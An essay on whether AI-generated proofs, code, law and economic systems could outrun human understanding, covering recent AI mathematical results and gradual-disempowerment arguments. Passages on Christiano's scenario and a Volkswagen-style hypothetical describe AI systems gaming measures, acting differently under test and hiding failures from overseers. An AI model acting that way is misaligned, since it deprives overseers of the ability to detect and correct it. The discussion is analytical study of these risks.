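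A person still has to check that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. For example, Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a formula containing division may not mean quite what a reader expects. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a general warning of this kind that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, gave to *The New York Times*.

Once someone has checked the statement, Lean can verify the proof but not explain it. It accepts a clumsy proof as readily as an elegant one and doesn't show which steps matter. Until recently, mathematicians usually gained verification and understanding together, because the only way to check a long proof was to follow its reasoning. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote in November that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", as Hindustan Times' *With AI,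 scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reported.

### A counterexample explained in a day

The shortest delay between a machine's discovery and a human explanation came in July 2026, with a discovery about the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns formulas that use only addition and multiplication to turn several numbers into the same number of new ones. Such a formula can be run backwards near a given input if different nearby inputs always give different outputs. The conjecture was that a formula that can be run backwards near every input can also be run backwards as a whole, so that no two inputs anywhere give the same output.

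On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a formula in three variables that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Work by Anthropic's Claude Fable had led to it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the formula in a proof checker other than Lean, and their entry, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, is dated the same day. Anyone with patience can confirm by hand that the formula sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0).

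The calculation does not explain how such a formula could exist. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a formula of this size must satisfy 1,299 equations but typically has only 120 adjustable coefficients, so it "appears like a massive miracle". Mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation, and Tao published his own version of it the day after the announcement.

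Anyone who remembers school algebra can follow the main idea. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. If you see only the product, (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), any of the three factors could have been the linear expression, with the other two making up the quadratic, so three different pairs give the same product. But if you know that the linear expression was x − 1 and the product then changes very slightly, the roots 1, 2 and 3 move only slightly, and you can still tell which one belongs to the linear expression. This multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally, which is what a counterexample needs. The rest of the construction reduces the inputs and outputs to three variables each.

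Even this explanation has a gap. One step relies on a certain surface having the same shape as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could show this by calculation but had no completely satisfying geometric reason for it. He also disclosed using a chatbot to discuss the problem and check some of his calculations. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, looked for a different kind of explanation. They found simple properties that account for which terms appear in the formula, but not for the numbers in front of them.

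Here, people took about a day to go from verifying the result to understanding fairly well why it holds. It helped that the formula fits on three lines.

### Unreadable papers with readable ideas

Longer proofs have taken more time. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that slightly more than five-twelfths of the remaining zeros lie on the line. Alpöge and a colleague named Furman then used Claude to raise the proportion to more than two-thirds.

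Experts called one early machine-generated proof "horrendous" to read, according to *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026), which proposes ways to measure how much two proofs differ. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that in August 2026 the French mathematician Youness Lamzouri gave up on a paper written by Claude after two hours because it was too complicated and "not human". The paper was about a problem connected with the Riemann hypothesis.

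By November, Ye (2026) had given a new, more familiar proof of the two-thirds result in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*. The proof was based on papers that human mathematicians had written about 25 years earlier, and Ye asked whether somebody could have combined their methods at the time. If so, the machine had found an argument that people could have found but overlooked.

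The same thing happened with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that an OpenAI model proved in October. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called OpenAI's papers horribly written. A few weeks later he said he had reduced the argument to half a page, Superinteressante reports. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said the proof combined ideas that people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or "mental capacity" to put together.

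Computer scientists were even quicker to understand AI proofs. On 26 October OpenAI released an AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. In early November a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can gain on most inputs of a certain kind. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

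These cases favour the threshold view. In each, a machine did what people had failed to do, and people could then understand the result. None of the proofs seems to have depended on an idea that humans cannot form. The cases also suggest that finding a paper incomprehensible at first is weak evidence that its ideas are beyond humans, since it may be unreadable because it is badly written.

Keating's remark about mental capacity slightly supports the opposite view. If people fail to combine known ideas because nobody can keep enough of them in mind, machines will keep finding combinations that we miss. We would understand these combinations afterwards, as long as each one could be shortened.

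### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis itself is a harder test. When Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it, he published a four-page note and about 17.4 million lines of Lean code, but he had no conventional proof. The next day the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library declared full confidence in the result. They had confirmed that all 175,187 files passed the checker, that the statement matched the real hypothesis and that the proof made no extra assumptions, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports.

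Alpöge did not fully understand the proof either. He had chosen the general approach, but Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. In a footnote, he said he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", Hindustan Times reported. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof in that condition. Calegari defended Alpöge by comparing him to someone who finds the right book in a library of all possible books but doesn't claim to have written it in the usual sense.

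Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know "what the proof is". Tao complained that they had learned almost nothing from it mathematically. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that he compared the process to strip-mining, which yields all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren.

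The number of lines of Lean code exaggerates the difficulty of understanding a proof. Claude finished translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean a week before one of the lectures behind *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The translation took some fourteen million lines, though number theorists have understood the proof since the 1990s. Lean requires many details that a specialist would skip, and AI systems tend to produce far more code than necessary. Alpöge admitted that his code was full of garbage. He had also said that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, but WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明* notes that he later called the figure a joke. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told the magazine that mathematicians working together could probably get a readable version below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000.

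Shorter versions appeared almost at once. By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had written a 265-page guide, although one central step rested on 13 assumptions he did not prove there. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, published a 76,000-line version of the code, less than half a percent of the original length. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Rubinstein has also set out the basic argument in 15 steps. Part of the argument builds mathematical objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large, and uses the conflict between these properties. As a simple example, a non-negative whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 must be zero.

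On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains the method. Holtz takes a certain weighted sum over primes and samples it only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). She weights each sample by roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so that the samples stand in for all the numbers between them. She then proves that if the average stays below a stated ceiling, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because a single zero off the critical line would make the sum swing high enough to exceed that ceiling.

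Holtz leaves the proof that the average stays below the ceiling to the Lean code, where it depends on a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. The length of the chain grows with the primes involved, and by most accounts Claude supplied this idea. The half of the argument that fits on six pages is therefore the one closest to what specialists already knew, and Claude's contribution is still the hardest part to explain.

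This may not last, since only twelve days separated Alpöge's announcement from Holtz's note, and Hindustan Times estimated that mathematicians could need months or even years to work out how the proof fits together. Mathematicians have taken longer than twelve days to work through new proofs by humans. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians did not finish writing out the details until 2006. Alessandro Masullo spent almost twelve years writing a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and Conrad spent months examining the 940-page draft. Most mathematicians could not follow either proof of the hypothesis today, but nobody concludes that Masullo's mind is on a higher level than theirs.

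An optimist could also cite Alpöge's guess that most of his argument will become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler one. But if the theta lifts have no short explanation, the Riemann hypothesis would become the first good example of a truth that machines can prove and people can only verify or follow piece by piece.

### Who does the explaining

AI helped people a lot in understanding these proofs. Holtz wrote her note with ChatGPT, and Rubinstein used AI for his guide. Two longer accounts of the Riemann proof, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, are largely the work of AI, and Root.cz says that no human has yet fully reviewed them. Superinteressante reports that Bryce Kerr, a mathematician in Australia, now asks an AI to explain the new ideas and overall picture of a machine's paper instead of reading it first, and then fills in the details himself.

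That is compatible with the threshold view, which allows people to use tools as long as they end up understanding the result themselves. But it makes understanding harder to recognise. In the past, a mathematician who could extend a new method to other problems had to understand it. On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced that it had extended the Riemann proof to a wider family of functions, but this is weak evidence that any person there understands the method.

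Tao divides mathematical work into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having the community digest it, and building it into theory and teaching. He thinks that AI and Lean speed up the first two but cannot complete the others alone. A person who finds a proof also learns which approaches fail and which steps are only technicalities, and some of this gets into the paper. Tao calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof. A machine may produce a correct proof without giving people any of this knowledge.

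The number of results can also limit how much people understand. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. Other reports give 377, perhaps because they count differently. If one specialist needed three months to digest each result, 700 results would take 175 years of specialists' time. Mathematicians could divide the work, but machines can now produce results much faster than people can digest them. A society might therefore be able to understand any result it chose to study, yet understand a shrinking share of what it relied on.

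In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission to the 2027 conference therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may still use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. The public list for 2027 had 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

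A video is a weak test, because an author can read out an AI-written script and nobody can interrupt with a question. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) reports that a group of theory faculty has suggested a more demanding test for hiring, in which committees check how well candidates understand their own papers. Both measures address the possibility that authors will not bother to understand the new proofs, without assuming that the proofs are beyond people.

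### Code that nobody read closely

Programmers face the same temptation with less protection, since most software has no equivalent of a Lean proof. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

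That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. If the new version is about as long as the old one, an engineer reading for ten hours a day would have had to get through 81 lines a minute to keep up, so nobody can have studied it all closely as it was written. But a translation is relatively easy to understand and check, because people already knew what the program was for and how it was organised, and programmers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. This kind of verification is less reliable than Lean's, because it covers only the cases somebody thought to try.

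Programmers may understand less of their code when an AI writes it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who just let it write the code. The code was simple enough for any of them to understand, so this comprehension gap reflects how they used the assistant rather than a limit on what they could grasp.

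### The questions people thought to ask

Nearly all the evidence from mathematics concerns questions that people had already asked. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and generations of mathematicians built theory around it, so they could relate the answer to what they already knew. The AI systems had also learned their mathematics from human writing. Tao thinks the Riemann proof draws on the full power of modern number theory and geometry, and another mathematician, Filippo Nuccio, said it seems to contain practically all the number theory of the last fifty years. A proof built from human concepts should be easier for people to understand than one built from concepts a machine developed itself.

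AlphaZero comes closer to that second situation, because it developed its ideas without human games. This probably helps explain why the lessons drawn from it were only partly successful, even though chess is far simpler than number theory and the grandmasters who studied them were among the best players in the world. But the grandmasters had only a few examples of each idea and no explanation in words. A machine that could discuss its plans might have taught them much more.

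A more capable system might also pose its own questions, and people could then have trouble understanding the theorems as well as the proofs. The Riemann hypothesis fits in a sentence, so experts could confirm within a day that Alpöge's code proved the right statement. Lean would also check a proof of a theorem whose statement ran to a thousand pages, but the result would be of little use to people who could not understand that statement.

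## Could the economy, law and government become unintelligible to the people living under them?

A comprehension gap would matter more in government and business than it does in mathematics, because laws, loan agreements and tax assessments bind people even if they cannot read them, whereas an unreadable theorem can be ignored without harm. Several writers think such a gap could open without any machine seizing power, through a long series of decisions that each seem sensible to the people making them.

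### From faster decisions to rules for machines

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest version of this argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems come to make most decisions faster, better and more cheaply than people do.
2. Companies and governments that keep people in charge of those decisions lose ground to rivals that don't.
3. Machines do more and more of the drafting and reading, so laws and contracts come to suit machines and not human readers.
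4. People stop learning what they no longer need for work, and lose the understanding they would need to object.
5. Institutions that can manage without people have less reason to serve them, and people can no longer correct the drift.

Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They think institutions serve people today, however imperfectly, partly because people deliberately put pressure on them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people for work, taxes and soldiers. This dependence may matter more than the pressure, but it is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. Countries that live on oil revenue give some idea of life without it, since their governments need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that lived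 on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position.

The second step depends on how much human oversight slows economic growth, which nobody has measured. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One insists on oversight and grows by 2.5% a year, while the other does without and grows by 3%. After thirty years the second economy is about 16% larger, a gap many voters might accept in order to stay in charge. If the growth rates were 3% and 10%, the second economy would be about seven times as large as the first, and the country with oversight would have trouble defending itself.

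Companies that supervise their machines too little also lose out to competitors. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. A competitor took it over the following year. Owners therefore have a commercial reason to keep some control over what their machines do where it affects profits, but no such reason to keep the rules intelligible to customers or the public.

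People might lose the relevant skills before machines take over the work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if students expect a machine to do a job soon, they have little reason to train for it. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that people would have fewer successful human experts to learn from. Governments tend to attend to whatever is most conspicuous, a habit that *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) calls policy myopia. This habit could speed up the loss of skills, because it would make human deliberation look like a wasteful delay, and the more officials delegated, the less able they would be to challenge the results.

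### Richer, with less say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between relative and absolute disempowerment. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, so imagine a $100 economy in which people spend $70 on what they want. Their spending then doubles to $140 while the economy grows to $1,400, most of it machines buying from machines. People are twice as rich, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 10%. So far, their disempowerment is only relative. If machines then bid up the price of land, energy and food to triple what it was, people's doubled income buys only two thirds as much of these as before, and further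 price rises would lead to absolute disempowerment.

Law and government would change in a similar way. In the milder case, elections continue, and politicians still sign the laws but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Officials might need one AI system to review another's decision. In the more severe case, people live under rules they can't understand or use without AI, so they can no longer take part in the legal system independently.

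Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worst economic case to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". The comparison describes the lack of comprehension well but fits the rest of their argument poorly. A farmer feeds cattle to sell them, whereas the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe is that nobody would need people for anything. Their other comparison, to Indigenous artists in North America, is closer. Many of these artists have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors had, but their cultures have little influence over the countries they live in.

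### Companies that sell only to each other

Kulveit and colleagues drew on a thought experiment in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines, each time for good business reasons. An automated fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If the whole economy were automated like this, it could still build mines, factories and even spaceships, even though nobody wanted them.

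Alexander also gave a good argument against his own scenario. The first companies sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of orders should end with a human customer. Every chain of share ownership should likewise end with a human owner. A mining company and a robot maker could in principle keep each other in business forever by trading steel for robots, but nobody has a reason to set up such a loop on purpose.

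Loops can start by accident, though. Alexander mentions a case from 2011, when two booksellers' programs raised the price of a textbook on fly genetics to more than $20 million. One program set its price slightly below the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and at that rate a $100 book passes $20 million in just over fifty rounds. Each rule is easy to understand, and so is the result once somebody looks at the two together. Nobody had to buy the book, and a biologist worked out what was happening by watching the prices for a few days.

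Alexander worried more about long chains. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the people it serves, and each passes on 99% of what the next one wants, only about 37% of what people want reaches the mine. The figure is illustrative, since customers complain and companies correct their mistakes. Alexander didn't expect the future to look like this, because he thought superintelligence would arrive before anybody could build an economy around it.

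### When the figures look fine

An economy could also become hard to understand while all its published figures were improving. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins with the point that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can prevent crime, and a politician can test whether voters feel helped more easily than whether they have been helped. Machine learning finds strategies by trial and error, so it is best at whatever people can measure quickly. At first, people notice when a measure goes wrong and replace it. Later, the system becomes too complicated for anyone to repair by reasoning about it, and people have to leave the repairs to more machines that also work by trial and error.

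In this scenario, the police reduce complaints by suppressing them, and voters believe that legislation is solving problems when it is hiding them. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but their attempts at reform are misdirected. Experts disagree about whether things are good or bad, partly because people do get richer for a while. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that control has been lost.

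In the discussion beneath *What failure looks like*, Christiano says his median expectation is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also explains why people might miss the failure he describes. Developers could train machines to act only in ways that look acceptable to people on video. The videos would continue to look fine, and people would have to grasp complicated facts beyond human comprehension to see what was wrong.

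Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues leave out political conflict. He argues that in these accounts every feedback loop makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without organised opposition. He thinks people will react to what they expect from AI as well as to what it does, and that their reactions may divert or reverse the trend.

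This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural resistance, and explain why they expect each to weaken. But Jedlička is right that they explain the pressure to delegate in much more detail than why resistance would fail. People can also resist an economy they don't understand. Few nineteenth-century factory workers could have explained the business cycle, but as Carvalho notes, upheaval and the threat of revolution led industrial countries to build welfare states. Those workers could stop the factories by going on strike, a form of power that Christiano's citizens might lack.

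### Thirty-six minutes and 147 days

Financial markets already contain a small version of the problem. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual-fund company began using a simple program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

To sell 75,000 contracts at that rate, the program needed total trading of about 830,000 contracts, which might have taken hours on a quiet day. But other programs began buying the contracts and reselling them to each other within seconds. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This trading added little real demand, but it raised the total volume, so the selling program sold faster and finished in about twenty minutes.

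During the flash crash, the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell nearly 1,000 points in less than half an hour, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010). Some shares briefly sold for a cent. An automatic safeguard halted trading in futures contracts for five seconds, which was long enough for buyers to return, and most prices soon recovered. The episode lasted about 36 minutes.

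Staff at the two federal agencies that regulate these markets published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, 2010). The final report followed on 30 September, 147 days after the crash (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). The explanation therefore took almost 5,900 times as long as the event. One lesson from the report, reprinted in *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010), is that selling programs and trading programs can quickly drive buyers away when they interact.

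An analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* took the report to mean that no one had manipulated the market. But in 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the same market that day. He pleaded guilty the following year, though economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

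The flash crash supports part of the argument for unintelligibility. Someone understood each program, but nobody foresaw what the programs would do together, and people were far too slow to follow it. However, people did work out most of what had happened, and they didn't need the full explanation to act. The five-second halt followed a rule people had written in advance, and WatersTechnology reports that regulators began a trial of similar halts for individual shares in June, more than three months before the final report.

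That worked because such crashes are rare. If an event that took 147 days to investigate happened every month, one team would finish two investigations in the first year and have ten left over. Hiring more teams would help, unless the events affected one another, because then nobody could explain one without explaining the rest.

### A hundred million words of law

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough measure of whether people can understand it. Legal scholars had already begun to do this. Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Law Over Time*, counted the words in federal statutes and regulations in the United States and Germany, and the cross-references that send a reader from one section to another. The last two columns here divide their reference counts by their word counts:

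| Federal law | Words, 1998 | Words, 2019 | References, 1998 | References, 2019 | Per 1,000 words, 1998 | Per 1,000 words, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statutes | 15.2 million | 21.4 million | 80,100 | 112,100 | 5 | 5 |
| US regulations | 43.9 million | 84.3 million | 134,600 | 348,400 | 3 | 4 |
| German statutes | 5.0 million | 7.7 million | 86,400 | 144,600 | 17 | 19 |
| German regulations | 3.9 million | 5.4 million | 33,500 | 47,100 | 9 | 9 |

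American federal law grew from 59 million words in 1998 to nearly 106 million in 2019. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed two years to read all of it in 1998 and three and a half in 2019. The word counts leave out court decisions, contracts and state laws.

The law's annual growth is less alarming than its total length. American law grew by about 2.2 million words a year, which a person could read in four weeks. If machines made it grow ten times as fast, one full-time reader could still get through the additions. Keeping up would take more reading than this, because legislators also replace old text, and net growth hides these changes (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020, *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*). Still, the law is unlikely to become too long for any human institution to follow.

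Interconnection matters more than length, since a reader who has to combine six sections to understand one rule can easily miss something. Most of the law grew longer without gaining many more references per word. The exception in the table is American regulation, where references per word rose by about a third. The counts leave out references between statutes and regulations, and German regulations also came to cite statutes much more often. But Coupette and colleagues found that new references tend to lead to sections that many others already cite, so the difficulty of navigating the law has grown more slowly than the number of references suggests. In 2019 about 45% of American sections neither cited another section nor were cited by one.

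Governments can also reverse the trend. Katz and colleagues report that Germany had more than 1,800 federal acts of any length in 2005 and deliberately cut the number to about 1,550 by 2011.

These figures end before AI could draft a usable statute, so they are only a baseline for measuring AI's effect on the law. Katz and colleagues attribute most of the growth in both countries to the welfare state and the taxes that pay for it. Legislators wrote many of these pages to provide pensions, health care and benefits that people had demanded. A longer statute book can therefore reflect citizens' influence, and anyone who uses its length to measure disempowerment will have to separate growth that reflects this influence from growth that reflects its loss.

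### Nobody knows how to make a pencil

The figures also suggest the strongest objection to the whole argument, which is that people have never understood the systems they live under. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning on this in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge an economy runs on exists only in pieces, scattered among millions of people, and that no planner could collect it. In his example, the price of tin rises because a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. People who use tin then economise on it, and most of them neither know nor need to know why the price rose.

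Leonard Read, an American campaigner for free markets, made the same point with a simpler object in his essay *I, Pencil* (1958). A pencil needs cedar, graphite, lacquer, brass and an eraser, and producing these takes saws, ships, mines and chemicals. No one person knows how to make all of these things. But pencils are cheap, and factories stop making them if people stop wanting them.

If Hayek is right, people never controlled the economy by understanding it. They influence it by refusing to buy things, voting governments out and taking companies to court. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity as a whole has no central authority, no stated goals and no deliberately designed way of controlling itself. On this view, AI can't take away comprehensive oversight, because nobody ever had it. An economy run by machines might be no harder for its customers to understand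 than the present one, and it might serve them better.

However, prices, votes and courts require different amounts of understanding. A shopper only has to know what she wants and what it costs. A voter needs some idea of whether things are going well and who is responsible. A judge needs the most, because she has to compare a decision with the rule that is supposed to justify it. Machines could therefore run an economy that responded well to shoppers under rules that no court could apply without the machines' help.

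Each of these needs something besides understanding. Prices respond to people in proportion to what they spend, so in the imaginary economy of $1,400, Hayek's system would work as smoothly as ever, but 90% of the demand would come from machines. Kulveit and colleagues can accept everything Hayek said about knowledge and still worry that people could lose their influence over the system. Alexander's reply, that people will still own the companies, answers that worry better than Hayek's does. A separate difficulty is whether owners can govern companies whose managers are far more expert than they are.

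### Is every part understood by someone?

Defenders of the unintelligibility argument often reply to Hayek that today somebody understands each part of the economy, even if nobody understands the whole. The miner knows about graphite and the chemist knows about lacquer. An economy run by machines might have parts that no person understands.

Taken literally, the reply is false, because society has long relied on things that nobody understood, so long as people could test whether they worked. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain, and researchers still disagree about exactly how general anaesthetics work. Skilled workers often can't explain what they do.

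But the reply is partly right about what happens when a part goes wrong. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University drove Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads and found that they gave off far more pollution than in official tests. The owners of about eleven million cars didn't know that software in the engine could recognise a test and clean up the exhaust while it lasted. The researchers hadn't read the software, but measuring the exhaust was enough to show that something was wrong. People could find out what it was and who was to blame because engineers at the company knew, and regulators could force the company to explain.

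If a machine had learned that behaviour because it produced good test results, without anyone writing it deliberately, the researchers could still have discovered the pollution. But there would have been no engineer to question and perhaps nobody who had meant to cheat. The present system therefore has an advantage even where people don't fully understand it, because its parts usually include people who can notice a problem, refuse to go along with it, or testify about it later.

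*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) describes how government could become unintelligible to the people living under it. The legal philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which computer algorithms organise decisions and limit how people can take part in them. He separates the complaint that such systems collect data about people secretly from the complaint that people can't follow the reasoning even when nothing is secret. He thought the second had received too little attention.

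Danaher fears that government could come to resemble an Amazon warehouse. People used to store books with books and kettles with kettles, so a worker could learn where things were. Amazon's software saves room by putting each item wherever there is a free space and recording the location. The workers know the system's purpose and its simple rule, but they can't find anything unless the software directs them. If government worked this way, he thinks its decisions would be less legitimate, because people subject to coercion should be able to examine the grounds for it and take part in the process.

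Danaher thought a taxpayer should be able to challenge the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just know that the program exists. He expected this to be hard because companies and agencies keep their programs secret, some programs learn rules that their own designers can't interpret, and each program works on top of many others. European law already gave people a right to human review of some important automated decisions, but he doubted that it would help if the reviewer couldn't understand the program either.

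He doesn't recommend getting rid of such systems. A program can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and it may treat minorities more fairly than a prejudiced official would. He thinks governments have to weigh these benefits against the loss of understanding and participation.

Danaher's standard is demanding. Most Americans already can't examine the grounds on which their government coerces them, because federal law runs to a hundred million words. He accepts that people rely on experts now, but calls this a compromise that we should abandon if we can. A more modest standard seems easier to defend. Anyone who receives a decision should be able to get the reasons for it, and somebody independent should be able to check whether those are the real reasons. Present-day courts often meet that standard, though slowly and at great expense, while a learned program that nobody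 can interpret doesn't meet it, however accurate it is.

### An interpreter for everyone

AI might also make these systems easier to understand. Most people who receive an eviction notice or a tax demand today either pay a lawyer to explain it or go without an explanation. An AI that explained it in plain words for almost nothing would help them understand more than they do now. Kulveit and colleagues compare dependence on AI with the existing need for lawyers, and they recommend developing AI delegates that could argue faithfully for people's interests. In fields such as law, they would also require AI output to be understandable to humans, though they warn that the more value such rules sacrifice, the harder companies will try to get around them.

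Danaher was doubtful about personal AI assistants. Companies and governments would have far more data than any citizen, and most people would depend on experts to build their assistants. He also pointed to chess, where teams of a person and a computer were then playing the best games in the world. Top players could handicap these teams by overruling the computer too often. If success requires deferring to the machine, he argued, an assistant might make people more passive.

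Chess seems a poor guide here. A chess team only wants to win, and questioning a good move wastes time. Someone who wants to know why her benefit payments have stopped isn't racing a clock, and she can ask as many questions as she likes. But Danaher's point about dependence still applies, because a person who can't understand the rule has to trust whoever explains it to her.

People already trust lawyers whose reasoning they can't check, but they have some protection. They can get a second opinion, and in court the other side's lawyer has every reason to expose a mistake. Suppose an AI interpreter misses one serious problem in ten. If a second interpreter misses just as many, but independently, both will miss only one problem in a hundred. If the second is a copy of the first, both will miss the same one in ten, and the second opinion is worthless. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests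 that humanity has been resilient because its many parts tended not to fail in the same way. A country where everyone consulted one company's model would lose that protection, especially if the benefits office used the same model to write its decisions.

People can test some of an interpreter's work without understanding how it operates. If it predicts that an appeal will succeed, the claimant can compare the prediction with the result. Researchers can give it documents with known errors and count how many it finds. With enough such tests, people could have good grounds to trust it, as they did with aspirin before anyone knew how the drug worked.

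Carl Shulman, another researcher on the risks of AI, disagreed with Christiano over roughly how far this goes in the discussion beneath *What failure looks like*. Shulman doubted that a society could stay half-controlled for long, as Christiano described. If people had machines that were fairly faithful to their wishes, they would use them to find and reverse the manipulation. If they had lost the ability to reverse it, they would soon lose almost all control. On his view, interpreters could help people who had started to lose control regain it, provided that the interpreters were honest enough from the start.

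An interpreter can go wrong without lying, though. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use AI now, describes how people working with AI systems could outcompete people working alone even if the results expressed human values less well. An interpreter could spread in the same way if people chose it because its explanations were quick and satisfying.

An interpreter's claims are hardest to check for the decisions that matter most to self-government. A citizen can check whether her interpreter was right about a tax refund by waiting for the money. If it tells her that a new constitution written by machines will be good for her grandchildren, she can ask other interpreters whether they agree, but she won't live to see who was right.

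## Would greater intelligence give machines power over people?

A comprehension gap alone would not make people subordinate to machines. The chimpanzee argument also depends on its fourth premise, that whoever has a large enough lead in intelligence ends up in charge. People who defend that premise usually treat power as a product of intelligence.

### From bare hands to nuclear weapons

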